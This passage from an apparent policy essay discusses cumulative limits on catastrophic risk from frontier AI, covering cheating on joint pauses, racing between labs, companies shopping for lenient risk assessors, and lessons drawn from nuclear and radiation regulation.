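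A joint cap would also become harder to enforce. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster. In the model, the follower would need twelve months to catch up in secret at the start, but less than six months two years later. Inspectors would therefore have less and less time to detect cheating.

Between companies, the case for a common limit is clearer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. In the model, a rule that sets the best common pace for all three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed,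 and in the model it doesn't slow the race.

However, a shared account could itself start a race, because three companies drawing on the same 1% would each have a reason to use it before the others do. The regulator could prevent this by giving each company a separate share, such as a third of every layer, and deciding in advance what a new company would receive.

### Shopping for low estimates

A cumulative cap gives a company more to gain from a low risk estimate. If the company persuades assessors to halve its estimated risk, it can operate for ten years instead of five at the same true risk. Under a monthly limit alone, the lower estimate only loosens the limit for that month.

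The AI Futures Project would average several assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company, so that no company could choose the most lenient assessor. Averaging would not help if all the companies pressed all the assessors in the same direction, so the regulator would also need to appoint and pay the assessors itself.

The work of assessing risk could also be divided. *Dark Speculation* recommends that one group invent detailed catastrophe scenarios while another estimates their probability and damage, and it sees value in keeping the groups independent. A company would then have to influence both to skew the estimate. Campos and colleagues also want each company to have internal auditors who are protected from pressure by coworkers and can challenge decisions about risk.

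Nuclear regulation deals with the problem partly by controlling how operators calculate risk. Reactor operators do their own calculations, but outside experts review their models, and operators need approval to use a method the regulator has not accepted. AI has no accepted method for calculating risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, points out that the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would assess companies mostly do not exist yet.

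Correcting old risk estimates would help too, because a company that obtained a low estimate this year would know that a more accurate one might later use up its allowance without warning. This would deter a company that expects to operate for decades more than one that expects to win the AI race within two years.

### A limit as an entitlement

When a law allows a risk of 0.2% a year, companies may feel entitled to use it, as many employers once treated compliance with the radiation dose limit as sufficient protection. Companies that plan around the allowance may also oppose lowering it later.

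Adding a cumulative limit gives a company some reason to stay far below its yearly limit, because any risk it avoids now leaves more allowance for later. Under a yearly limit alone, it gains nothing by doing so, because unused allowance expires. The incentive works only if each company has its own share of the cumulative limit.

A separate duty to reduce risk would do more. Radiation regulators used ALARA for this purpose, and the reactor rules require action when a repair reaches a tenth of its limit. An AI regulator could require a company that expects to exceed 0.02% in twelve months to explain which safer methods it considered and why it rejected them. The law could also state that the allowance is not property and that the regulator may lower it without compensation, though companies could still lobby against a reduction.
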